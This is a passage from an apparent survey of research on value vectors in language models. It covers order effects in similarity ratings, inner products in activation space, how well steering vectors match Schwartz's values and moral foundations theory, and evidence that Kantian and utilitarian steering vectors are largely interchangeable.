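Adding a fixed offset v to a still changes the score by vᵀMb, which doesn't depend on a. With v = (0, 1), the score always rises by 1. In a real transformer, the effect on the output is less regular because later steps are nonlinear, not because M is asymmetric.

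Order can also change the result when the similarity function itself is symmetric. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) describes a method motivated by comparisons between ethical theories and the European Union's AI Act. Theories such as deontology and consequentialism share words like *harm* and *fairness*, which make them all look similar to the Act. To find what deontology contributes on its own, the method removes the words it shares with consequentialism before comparing it with the Act. Swapping the two theories usually gives a different score, although both comparisons use the same symmetric cosine. This differs from Tversky's asymmetry because the two scores compare different theories with the Act.

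### Order effects in language models' ratings

Language models compute with vectors throughout, so a model that gives asymmetric similarity ratings would show that asymmetric judgments don't rule out vector representations. Uprety and colleagues looked for such ratings by asking eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, about Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries. They tested each model with three wordings of the question and four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), for 96 combinations in all.

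All the models rated some pairs differently in the two orders. Uprety and colleagues then applied a stricter test. The ratings had to be reliably higher when the less prominent country came first, and this asymmetry had to disappear when the model saw both orders in one prompt. They report that 9 of the 96 combinations passed, but list only 8. Llama 3 8B passed with one wording at temperatures of 0.001 and 0.5, and GPT-4 passed once, with the wording closest to the original study.

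This is weak evidence that language models share the human asymmetry. At a significance level of 5 per cent, about 5 of the 96 combinations would show a significant difference by chance. Three of the eight listed combinations used the wording "how similar are country A and country B", for which Tversky predicted no asymmetry. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models largely show no significant asymmetry.

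The counterexample, however, only requires different ratings for the two orders, not a human-like pattern. Random word choice can't easily explain the result for Llama 3 8B, because at a temperature of 0.001 the model nearly always outputs the most probable word.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) examined evaluations instead of similarity ratings. GPT-4o's evaluations depended slightly on whether a man or a woman was mentioned first. People and the version of Claude in the study showed no such effect. GPT-4o computes with vectors but was more sensitive to order than people were, so sensitivity to order is a poor guide to whether a system uses vectors.

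### Other inner products

Cosine similarity in the raw activation space is only one way to compare two vectors. A language model calculates the probability of a next token y from the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the last layer's activation for the text x and γ(y) is a vector for the token. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, the dot products, and therefore the model's outputs, stay the same. But the cosines between token vectors generally change, so we can't determine from the outputs alone which cosines are right.

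Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose among the possibilities by asking that causally separable concepts, such as the sex of a noun's referent and the noun's language, be at right angles. They call the result a causal inner product. Nguyen and Leng give its usual form,

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula reduces the influence of directions along which token vectors vary a lot. Suppose they vary independently on two axes, with a variance of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, so they look almost the same. Their causal inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0, which puts them at right angles.

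Critics doubt that these right angles reveal much about concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they appear practically everywhere, "even at places they should not". Vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular regardless of what they represent, and rescaling by the covariance can bring them even closer to perpendicular.

The causal inner product doesn't explain asymmetric judgments either. Every inner product is symmetric, so using a different one changes which concepts count as similar but never makes A more similar to B than B is to A.

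The choice of inner product matters less for steering, because a plain mean of differences doesn't require one. Nguyen and Leng's method uses one to scale each difference, and they tried both ordinary length and a length based on the causal inner product. The choice changes only how much each pair contributes to the offset.

Nguyen and Leng also explain why Park's definitions don't fit concepts like truthfulness. The definitions rely on pairs of single tokens, such as *king* and *queen*, but no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Fairness has the same problem because it usually depends on who gets what and why.

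### The danger of explaining everything

A defender of the argument can reply that if these constructions may use any readout, the claim that concepts are vectors fits every possible set of judgments, so no judgments could test it.

The reply is correct about unrestricted readouts. We can give each of Johannesson's nine countries its own axis, so that the first is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. The score aᵀMb for two countries is then the entry of M in the first country's row and the second country's column. We could copy all 72 ratings into M, and the theory would fit them perfectly whatever they were.

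The bias model is more restrictive. If F leaves the ratings unchanged, the difference between the two orders is

p(i,j) − p(j,i) = [c(j) − r(j)] − [c(i) − r(i)],

so these differences must add up. If A is 1 point more similar to B than B is to A, and B is 1 point more similar to C than C is to B, then A must be 2 points more similar to C than C is to A. Asymmetries can never go round in a circle.

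A non-symmetric matrix does allow asymmetries that run in a circle. With the matrix used above, three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees form such a circle. Each vector is more similar to the next than the next is to it, by 0.87, and the same holds between the third and the first. An experimenter could therefore refute the bias model by finding reliable asymmetries of this kind, much as Corter found evidence against density.

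Fitting data is also easier than predicting it, which makes the success of Johannesson's model with complete data less impressive. The model uses 44 numbers (36 symmetric similarities and 8 independent ratios of prominence) to describe 72 ratings. When Johannesson withheld some of the ratings and predicted the full set from the rest, the model matched the symmetric model's best result only if about 15 or fewer were missing.

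Psychologists can't directly observe a stored concept or its readout, so they can adjust their account of one to protect assumptions about the other. Training fixes the readout in a language model, so researchers can't invent one that makes a steering vector work.

A claim about activations can be empty if it allows too many transformations. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues about comparing two models on a sample of texts. If each activation contains at least as many numbers as there are texts, a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear change generally can't distinguish the two models' activations, whatever the models have learned. A claim that two models represent fairness alike would be nearly worthless if it allowed all of those changes.

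Showing that asymmetric judgments don't rule out vectors is therefore no evidence that a concept such as fairness has a constant offset. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial fraction of the papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis use it mainly as an assumption to justify tools such as probes and steering vectors. Researchers have to test that assumption for a value such as fairness by trying to steer that value.

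### Why context still matters for a fixed offset

The argument against vector representations fails because it relies on the unstated assumption that similarity judgments measure distances. Biases, changing weights and non-symmetric scores can each produce non-metric judgments from vectors.

Context is a more serious problem because it can change what an offset does. In the attention example, adding v = (0, 1) to a raised the score by 1. If a different context changes the lower right entry of M from 1 to −1, the order effect stays the same, with a score of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. But vᵀMb is now −1, so the same offset lowers the score by 1.

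Changing the multiple of v can't correct this, because a larger multiple raises the score further in the first context and lowers it further in the second, while a negative multiple reverses both effects. A researcher could use a different vector in each context, but would then need to know which context the model was in and would no longer be steering with one fixed offset.

Values could plausibly create this difficulty. Suppose an employee finds out that a colleague has been falsifying safety records. Loyalty may favour silence in a text where it means a duty to the colleague, but favour reporting the fraud in a text where it means a duty to the firm or its customers. If a model's later layers use the same direction in both cases but link it to opposite recommendations, the same loyalty vector will encourage silence in the first text and disclosure in the second. This could happen even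 if texts about families, armies and firms all yielded the same offset.

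## Whether value vectors in models match human value theories

A vector for loyalty may also change how much weight a model gives to obedience, tradition or fairness. Psychologists have theories about which values go together and which conflict, so researchers can check whether value vectors are related in the same way. Two teams did this in 2026, one mainly with Schwartz's theory of basic values and the other with moral foundations theory. Both found some agreement with the human theories, but less than their summaries suggest.

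### Two theories and their data

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published his theory in 1992, with tests in 20 countries. It arranges values around a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence, which concerns the people close to us, is next to universalism, which concerns everyone and the natural world. Self-direction is opposite conformity. The values also form four larger groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence.

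Schwartz's circle is based on people's ratings of how much each value matters to them. A statistical method called smallest-space analysis places values closer together the more strongly their ratings correlate. Since people don't judge how similar benevolence is to universalism, the circle is not evidence for or against Tversky's claims about similarity. It also couldn't reveal an asymmetry, because the correlation between two sets of ratings is the same in both directions.

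Values can be close on Schwartz's circle of values without meaning the same thing. Tradition and security both belong to conservation, but keeping customs is different from staying safe. Self-direction and conformity are on opposite sides of the circle, but both concern who decides how a person acts.

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Researchers test it with questionnaires and with short scenarios that people rate for wrongness. The theory classes care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations and the other three as "binding" ones, which hold groups together. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. They also found that relations between the foundations vary across societies, so these two categories may not be universal.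 Other psychologists reject the division into foundations and argue that moral judgments reduce to perceived harm.

Schwartz's theory makes more precise predictions than moral foundations theory, which predicts only which foundations belong together. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle and gives every pair a distance around it.

### Twenty values on a circle

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested a 20-value version of the circle. They assembled 26,428 contrast pairs, each with a question, an answer that expresses one value and an answer meant to be neutral towards it. About 97 per cent came from a collection of arguments on subjects such as politics and religion, which crowdworkers had labelled with values. A language model wrote the neutral answers for these pairs. The team sampled 200 pairs per value and computed vectors with seven steering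 methods.

With 20 values, neighbours on the circle are 18 degrees apart. For two values that are k steps apart, the predicted similarity is

cos(18° × k).

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 value vectors from each vector, then compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with the predictions for all 190 pairs. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

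The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the base model, before instruction tuning, chose the answer expressing the steered value.

| Source of the vectors | Fit to circle, base model | Fit to circle, instruction-tuned model | Steering gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Mean differences in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
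| Optimisation on preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Optimisation on answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Approximate training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The three methods that come below mean differences instead use the model's output to search for a vector that makes the model prefer the right answer, regardless of how the model represents the value. Two other methods, which move activations along curved paths, had correlations of 0.40 and 0.27 in the base model.

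In Qwen, two of the three behaviour-based methods steered almost as well as the sparse features, although their vectors hardly fit the circle. A vector can therefore steer a value without reproducing the human relations between values. This is evidence against the last step of the argument from similarity, which assumes that a model can be steered along a value only if it organises that value as people do.

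In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, mean differences had a correlation of 0.50 with the circle and raised accuracy by 17.6 points, while the three behaviour-based methods had correlations between −0.05 and 0.11 and raised it by only 6 to 7.5 points. The claim that the two kinds of method steer about equally well holds for Qwen but not for Llama.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened the fit for every method, and by about half for mean differences. This matters because most people use instruction-tuned models. Within the same family, larger models fit better. In base versions of Qwen3.5, the correlation for mean differences rose from 0.25 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 with 9 billion. But the larger Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee a better fit.

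### How much a correlation of 0.51 shows

Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Perfect agreement is unlikely because Schwartz's circle only approximates people's ratings. Applying the same formula to those ratings would give a useful benchmark.

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the best result. That overstates the certainty, because their test treats the 190 pairs as independent. The pairs come from 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs, so one badly estimated vector affects 19 cosines. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the 20 values many times and count how often the shuffled circle fits as well as the real one.

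The labels are another concern because they overlap. The source collection has 9,324 arguments but yielded about 25,500 contrast pairs, so a typical argument is an example of two or three values. If crowdworkers often gave the same argument both "caring" and "concern for equality", the averages for these values would be similar partly because they came from the same texts.

To check this, the team built a second dataset, favouring arguments with a single label, but found only enough of them to fill about half of it. In the Qwen base model, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features, from 0.46 to 0.32 for mean differences, and from 0.22 to 0.12 for raw activations. Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in the sample, but fewer shared labels could also explain it. Correlations for the behaviour-based methods stayed below 0.08, so the difference between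 methods remained. Changing the wording had much less effect. After a language model paraphrased every question and answer, the correlations were 0.44 for sparse features and 0.46 for mean differences.

Subtracting the average vector also changes what the cosines mean. Suppose the average of all 20 vectors is (5, 0), the vector for tradition is (5, 1) and the vector for stimulation is (5, −1). The cosine between tradition and stimulation is 0.92, so adding either vector changes the activation in much the same way. After the subtraction, the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

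The subtraction is reasonable for testing the circle. It removes anything the 20 vectors share, such as a difference between human and machine writing, and perhaps part of the general good-versus-bad direction that Kozlowski and Boutyline found. But with the mean-difference method, researchers add the original vector, which still includes the shared part, so two values can be opposites on the recovered circle and still have similar steering vectors.

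Because it compares one symmetric measure with another, the test also can't detect asymmetry.

### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation and about 200 more for breaches of social norms. They started from an established set and had a language model write more. In one scenario for care, a girl smirks at a stranger who has dropped a phone.

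They computed a vector for care by subtracting the average activation for the social-norm scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. Both kinds of scenario describe someone behaving badly, so the vector should mostly reflect the kind of wrong rather than the difference between right and wrong. This is one practical way to at least partly separate what a moral concept describes from the judgment it expresses.

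The team then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post by how far its activation extended along the vector, and compared posts about the foundation with posts that had no moral content. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was above 0.55 for all five foundations in each of the seven base models.

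The vectors carry over from short scenarios to ordinary writing, but only weakly. Across the base models, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Even at 0.61, the comparison post scores higher 39 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues also used the Reddit posts to choose the best layer for each case, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Their description of the foundations as "highly separable" is too strong for these results.

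The relations between foundations did not match the theory either. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, and loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. Yu and colleagues suggest that training that rewards compliance may have moved fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. They don't treat the result as evidence about how people think.

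Abootorabi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with the six-foundation version of the theory. With mean differences, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher for foundations in the same group than for those in different groups. With raw activations, the difference was close to zero. Both findings can be right because six of the seven same-group pairs consist of binding foundations, so a close match between loyalty and authority can raise the average even if care and equality are far apart.

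### Steering answers to questionnaires

Yu and colleagues next added the vectors while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire with a five-point scale. They calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave the five ratings. They varied the strength of the vectors from −20 to +20 per cent of the typical activation length at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost linearly with strength.

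That test is easier to pass than it sounds. The team tried every layer and, where possible, chose one that met their standard for a rising straight line. A smooth function usually responds almost linearly to small changes in its input, in any direction. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a random vector might produce a positive slope at one of them, so a comparison with random vectors would help interpret the 68 successes.

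The size of the effect varies between models. At the reported slope of 1.42, the largest dose raises the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. For Mistral-7B, the same calculation gives an increase of 0.52 points after instruction tuning but only 0.03 before it. In the Qwen models, by contrast, slopes were two to four times smaller after instruction tuning. Within the range of doses used, steering with these vectors lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models that the team checked.

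Sparse features were often more effective here too. When Yu and colleagues combined the ten features most closely aligned with each foundation's vector, the slope was steeper than for the original vector in 17 of 20 cases. But in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the loss in general knowledge rose to about 3.4 points.

The main weakness is that the team scored only the foundation they were steering. The appendices don't show whether the care vector also raised loyalty or authority, so the experiment doesn't test whether the vector affects only care. A vector that simply made the model choose higher numbers could appear to steer any of the five foundations. Loyalty and authority are also close together in every model, which is another reason to check for side effects.

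A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Yu and colleagues steered the models with a vector pointing from authority to care while the models answered a Schwartz questionnaire. They subtracted each model's average rating to remove any general preference for higher numbers. According to moral psychology, moving towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The team tested these four values and two of Schwartz's larger groups, self-transcendence and conservation.

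Of the 84 results, 64 (76 per cent) had the predicted sign. Eight of the 14 models had the predicted sign on all six measures, while the base version of Mistral-7B had it on none. The six measures overlap, because self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence, so the 84 results provide less evidence than 84 independent results would. Some effects with the predicted sign were negligible, such as a slope of 0.001 for benevolence in one Qwen model. Answers to a question about political views moved in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that instruction tuning makes models less likely to state political views.

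These are all ratings, and a model that rates loyalty as more important may still give the same advice about a disloyal friend. Panickssery and colleagues had already found, using a sycophancy vector, that a model's multiple-choice answers can differ from what it says in conversation. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, scored free text for Schwartz values, moral foundations, rights and duties. They steered mainly by prompting, and found that changing activations gave only limited control.

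### Effects on other values

Abootorabi and colleagues measured side effects by steering towards each of the 20 values in turn and recording the change in accuracy on questions about the other 19. This gives a table of 380 effects. Because some vectors are stronger than others and some values are easier to raise, they subtracted the average of each row and each column.

With vectors based on activation differences, the remaining effects tended to follow the circle. The team averaged these effects at each distance, from one step to ten, and checked whether the averages declined with distance. In Qwen, the rank correlation with the predicted decline ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for these methods and from 0.08 to 0.20 for the behaviour-based ones. In Llama, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 for the activation-based methods and was negative for the behaviour-based ones.

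The team describes this as raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the adjusted table doesn't show that accuracy on opposing values fell. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises accuracy by 12 points on neighbouring values and by 4 on opposing ones. If the average gain is 8 points, subtracting it leaves +4 and −4, so the opposing values look suppressed even though accuracy on them rose.

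Fit to the circle helps predict these effects. Across 14 combinations of method and model, it correlated at 0.84 with how closely the side effects followed Schwartz's theory. Steering gain on the target value correlated at 0.78 with the same measure, and with only 14 cases the difference could easily be chance. On a second measure, based on Schwartz's groups of values, fit to the circle had a larger advantage of 0.18.

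### Steering A and measuring B, then the reverse

The effect of the obedience vector on tradition can differ from the effect of the tradition vector on obedience, whereas the cosine between the two vectors is the same in either order. The two effects come from separate experiments, and comparing them for every pair of values would show whether steering is asymmetric. Abootorabi and colleagues collected the necessary measurements but compared them only with the symmetric predictions of the circle.

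A difference between the two directions could have a dull explanation. Let T(A,B) be the effect of steering towards A on B, and suppose it is the sum of the strength of A's vector, the responsiveness of B and a symmetric relation between them. Then

T(A,B) − T(B,A) = [strength(A) − responsiveness(A)] − [strength(B) − responsiveness(B)].

This has the same form as the bias model of similarity judgments. Subtracting row and column averages largely removes such asymmetries. Any reliable asymmetry that remains would be specific to the pair being compared.

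How much steering can raise a model's score for a value depends partly on how high that score already is. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's score for a value before steering and the change that steering produced. If a model already scores highly on benevolence, other vectors can hardly raise that score, but the benevolence vector can still affect other values.

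The existing table is also coarse. Abootorabi and colleagues held out a tenth of each value's 200 contrast pairs for testing, or about 20 questions, so one changed answer moves an effect by 5 percentage points. A proper test would need many more questions per value.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether steering one behaviour affects another in the same way as the reverse, using 67 behaviours of AI assistants, such as conciseness, empathy and refusal. They generated about 128,000 texts with each of three models and had another model score every text on all 67 behaviours. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours with reliable effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty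 made it less thorough. A stricter test confirmed 174 of the 182 opposite-sign pairs that had enough data.

No symmetric measure can predict both signs when two values' effects on each other have opposite signs. In these experiments, the cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best modified version explained 23 per cent. Cosine did better at predicting the sign of the largest effects, so it is a rough guide to side effects but unreliable for particular pairs.

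Simple vector addition is enough to produce opposite signs, because the direction that brings out a behaviour can differ from the direction the model's later layers use to express it. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their readouts are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). To find an effect, we take the dot product of the steering vector and the readout:

- Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1.
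- The thoroughness vector raises disclosure by 0.5.
- The disclosure vector changes thoroughness by −0.5.

Steering could therefore work even if values affect one another asymmetrically. The asymmetry would mainly be a problem for anyone who uses cosines, or Schwartz's circle, to predict what else a value vector will change.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models' value vectors with human theories of Schwartz values or moral foundations. Kim and colleagues come close with prompts that target two values at once. When told to reject two opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one much more than the other. But each prompt changed both values, so the result doesn't show how changing one affects the other. Yipeng Kang and colleagues inferred causal graphs of values from questionnaire answers and changes to sparse features. According to Abootorabi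 and colleagues, these graphs differed from a human reference graph but helped reduce side effects. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that vectors for competing ethical theories tend to move both theories' scores in the same direction.

Running the test on the 20 Schwartz values would be fairly simple, since Abootorabi and colleagues have released their code and data. Connecting the result to Tversky's work would also require new human data. Researchers would have to ask one group how similar obedience is to tradition and another how similar tradition is to obedience, then check whether the human and steering asymmetries occur in the same pairs.

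## Whether a vector for one ethical theory steers that theory

Yu and colleagues' vectors raised questionnaire scores almost linearly, but each vector may also have raised scores for moral foundations it wasn't meant to steer. Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun designed a test for this problem and applied it to two rival ethical theories. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, they found that a vector for either theory has much the same effect as a vector for the other.

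The theories are Kantian deontology, in which an act is right or wrong depending on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which only the act's effects on people's welfare matter. They disagree about a lie that would save a life, but they often lead to the same advice, so Xu and Sun scored the reasons in each answer. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both advise against deceiving a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good.

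### The competing-target test

Experimenters usually compare steered answers with unsteered ones, or with answers steered by a random vector. A vector that made a model reason about ethics in any style would pass both checks. Xu and Sun instead compare them with answers steered by the rival theory's vector.

1. Build a Kantian vector v_K and a utilitarian vector v_U by the same method from the same situations.
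2. Steer the model with each vector in turn, and score every free-text answer for both theories.
3. Subtract the Kantian score under v_U from the Kantian score under v_K. Do the reverse for the utilitarian score, and average the two differences. This average is the specificity.
4. Confirm that plain instructions to apply one theory or the other do separate the scores. This is the positive control, which shows that the model can tell the theories apart and that the scoring can detect it.

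To build the vectors, they recorded the activation of the last prompt token at layer 20 of 32, once with a neutral instruction to make a decision and give reasons, and once with an instruction that also named and defined a theory. The steering vector is again the average difference between the two activations, and two other ways of computing it gave almost the same direction.

A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by 6 gives a score from 0 to 1. Xu and Sun chose 1/12, or half a point out of 6, as the smallest useful specificity. They called two vectors interchangeable only if they had 95 per cent confidence that the specificity was below 1/12, which is stricter than failing to find a difference.

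The following invented scores show how a vector can look successful and fail the test.

| Vector added | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Utilitarian | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, and the utilitarian vector raises the utilitarian score by 0.16. But the differences in step 3 are only 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 and 0.66 − 0.65 = 0.01, so the specificity is 0.015.

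Averaging the two differences keeps us from mistaking a stronger vector for a more specific one. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.2 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.1, the matching vector's effect minus the other vector's effect would be 0.1 on the Kantian score and −0.1 on the utilitarian score, which average to zero.

### Results for the two theories

Xu and Sun tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 32 situations not used to build the vectors. The table gives the specificity of the instructions and of the vectors at the larger of two doses. The last column shows how often the two vectors produced the same answer word for word.

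| Model | Instruction naming the theory | Instruction defining the theory | Steering vectors | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 33% |

Instructions separate the theories almost as well as the scale allows, but the vectors hardly separate them. Even the upper limits of the estimates for the vectors, 0.012 to 0.035, are less than half of 1/12.

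In one situation, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer recommended following the policy, mentioned fairness, due process and harm to an innocent student, and scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Adding either theory's vector changed a few words and left both scores at 0.83. Prompting OLMo to use Kantian reasoning raised the Kantian score to 1 and lowered the utilitarian score to 0, so the prompt separated the scores mainly by removing utilitarian reasons. The Kantian score was already high without steering, which left little room for a vector to raise it.

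The doses in this experiment were small, with the larger one only a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length, which is the length of the average difference the instruction makes to the activation. At these doses the vectors barely changed either score, and two vectors that do almost nothing will look interchangeable. In Qwen, when the two vectors gave identical answers, most of those answers also matched the unsteered one. The identical answers from Llama and OLMo are more informative, because nearly all of those checked differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed it in the same way.

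Xu and Sun therefore also ran the vectors at their full natural length, though on only eight situations. The specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03, but the estimates for OLMo and Qwen were too uncertain to rule out a value above 1/12.

No human graded the answers. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored 720 answers from each steered model. The two graders' utilitarian scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34, and Claude's Kantian scores were lower by 0.26 to 0.39 on average. In both sets of scores, instructions separated the theories but the vectors did not. The scores can therefore reveal large differences, but the two sets of Kantian scores agree so weakly that they could easily miss small ones.

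### Shared and specific components

Any two vectors can be written as the sum and difference of a shared component s and a specific component d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2.

If both vectors have a length of 1 and their cosine is c, the squared length of s is (1 + c)/2 and that of d is (1 − c)/2. Xu and Sun found that d accounts for 5 to 8 per cent of the squared length. The cosine is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90 at 5 per cent and 1 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.84 at 8 per cent.

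Suppose the horizontal axis is s and the vertical axis is d. With a cosine of 0.90, v_K is about (0.97, 0.22) and v_U is about (0.97, −0.22). At a dose of 3, both vectors move the activation 2.9 units in the shared direction. The only difference is that v_K also moves it 0.7 units up, while v_U moves it 0.7 units down.

The large shared component follows from how Xu and Sun built the vectors. An instruction to apply Kant's theory differs from a neutral instruction in that it includes a request for a theory and specifies which one. The request for a theory is the same in both vectors, so it ends up in s.

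To check this interpretation, they recorded activations for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory and for a non-moral paragraph of the same length. At every layer, s was closer to the direction for the unnamed theory than to the direction for the non-moral paragraph. Vectors for virtue ethics and two kinds of contract theory also shared this component, with cosines of at least 0.6 between any two of the five theories. Adding the vector for the non-moral paragraph changed neither the Kantian nor the utilitarian score, so the effect doesn't come merely from a longer prompt.

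However, the shared component isn't neutral between the theories. Adding it alone moved answers towards Kantian reasoning by a seventh to a third as much as an instruction did. Random vectors of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth as much as the instruction, because they lowered the utilitarian score without changing the Kantian one. The shared component's effect was clearly larger than that of random vectors only in OLMo.

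Other studies suggest that moral concepts share more than a request. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate linear probe for each of six moral foundations. The probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts. That overlap is specific to morality, but it is far smaller than the 0.84 to 0.90 between the two theory vectors. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that in 13 open models, directions for six moral systems are geometrically distinct but can substitute for one another when researchers intervene on them. It attributes this to a shared set of directions for endorsement. A shared request and a shared endorsement could both be real, since what two vectors share depends on the contrasts used to compute them.

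### Tones and professional perspectives

To test whether the problem is limited to ethics, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way. Their cosine was only 0.2 to 0.5, so d accounted for 25 to 40 per cent of the squared length. The table compares the specificity of the tone and theory vectors on eight situations, with each vector at twice its natural length.

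| Model | Theories, instruction | Theories, vectors | Tones, instruction | Tones, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors separate, with a quarter to four tenths of the effect of an instruction, and each moves the text towards its own tone. OLMo's result of 0.14 for the theories is above 1/12, but it doesn't show that the utilitarian vector produces utilitarian reasoning, because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it more. At least one of the two also damaged the quality of the text beyond the limit Xu and Sun had set.

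The difference between the tone vectors and the theory vectors doesn't come from the scoring alone, because instructions separated the theories even better than they separated the tones. The scoring could still make tones easier to separate, since a text can hardly become both more optimistic and more pessimistic, while an answer can easily mention both duty and welfare.

Xu and Sun also compared instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective. The vectors for these instructions shared a large component too, and its cosine with the ethical s was about 0.7. Xu and Sun didn't steer with these vectors, so the evidence is only geometric. It suggests that the difficulty arises whenever researchers contrast "take this perspective" with "take no particular perspective", whether or not the perspective is moral.

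### Steering with the difference alone

If s causes the trouble, steering with d might fix it. Xu and Sun subtracted the average activation under the utilitarian instruction from the average under the Kantian one, which cancels the request for a theory that both instructions share. At its natural length, this vector had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction, no better than a random vector. Lengthening it raised the effect to between a quarter and four tenths before the text became too incoherent or inaccurate, while random vectors of similar length reached at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, the effect was just under half in Llama and Qwen, but the quality of their text fell too far, and all of OLMo's answers ran until they hit the length limit.

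The tone vectors also achieved a quarter to four tenths. When a vector isolates the contrast between two ethical theories, that contrast is, by this measure, about as steerable as the contrast between two tones. But the measurement depends on the grader. Claude's grades showed no gain in Llama or OLMo from adding the difference in the Kantian direction.

Xu and Sun found that giving each situation its own vector worked no better than using the average vector. They computed each vector from the model's activations for that situation under the two instructions, to test whether the shortfall arose because an average over many situations suits none of them exactly.

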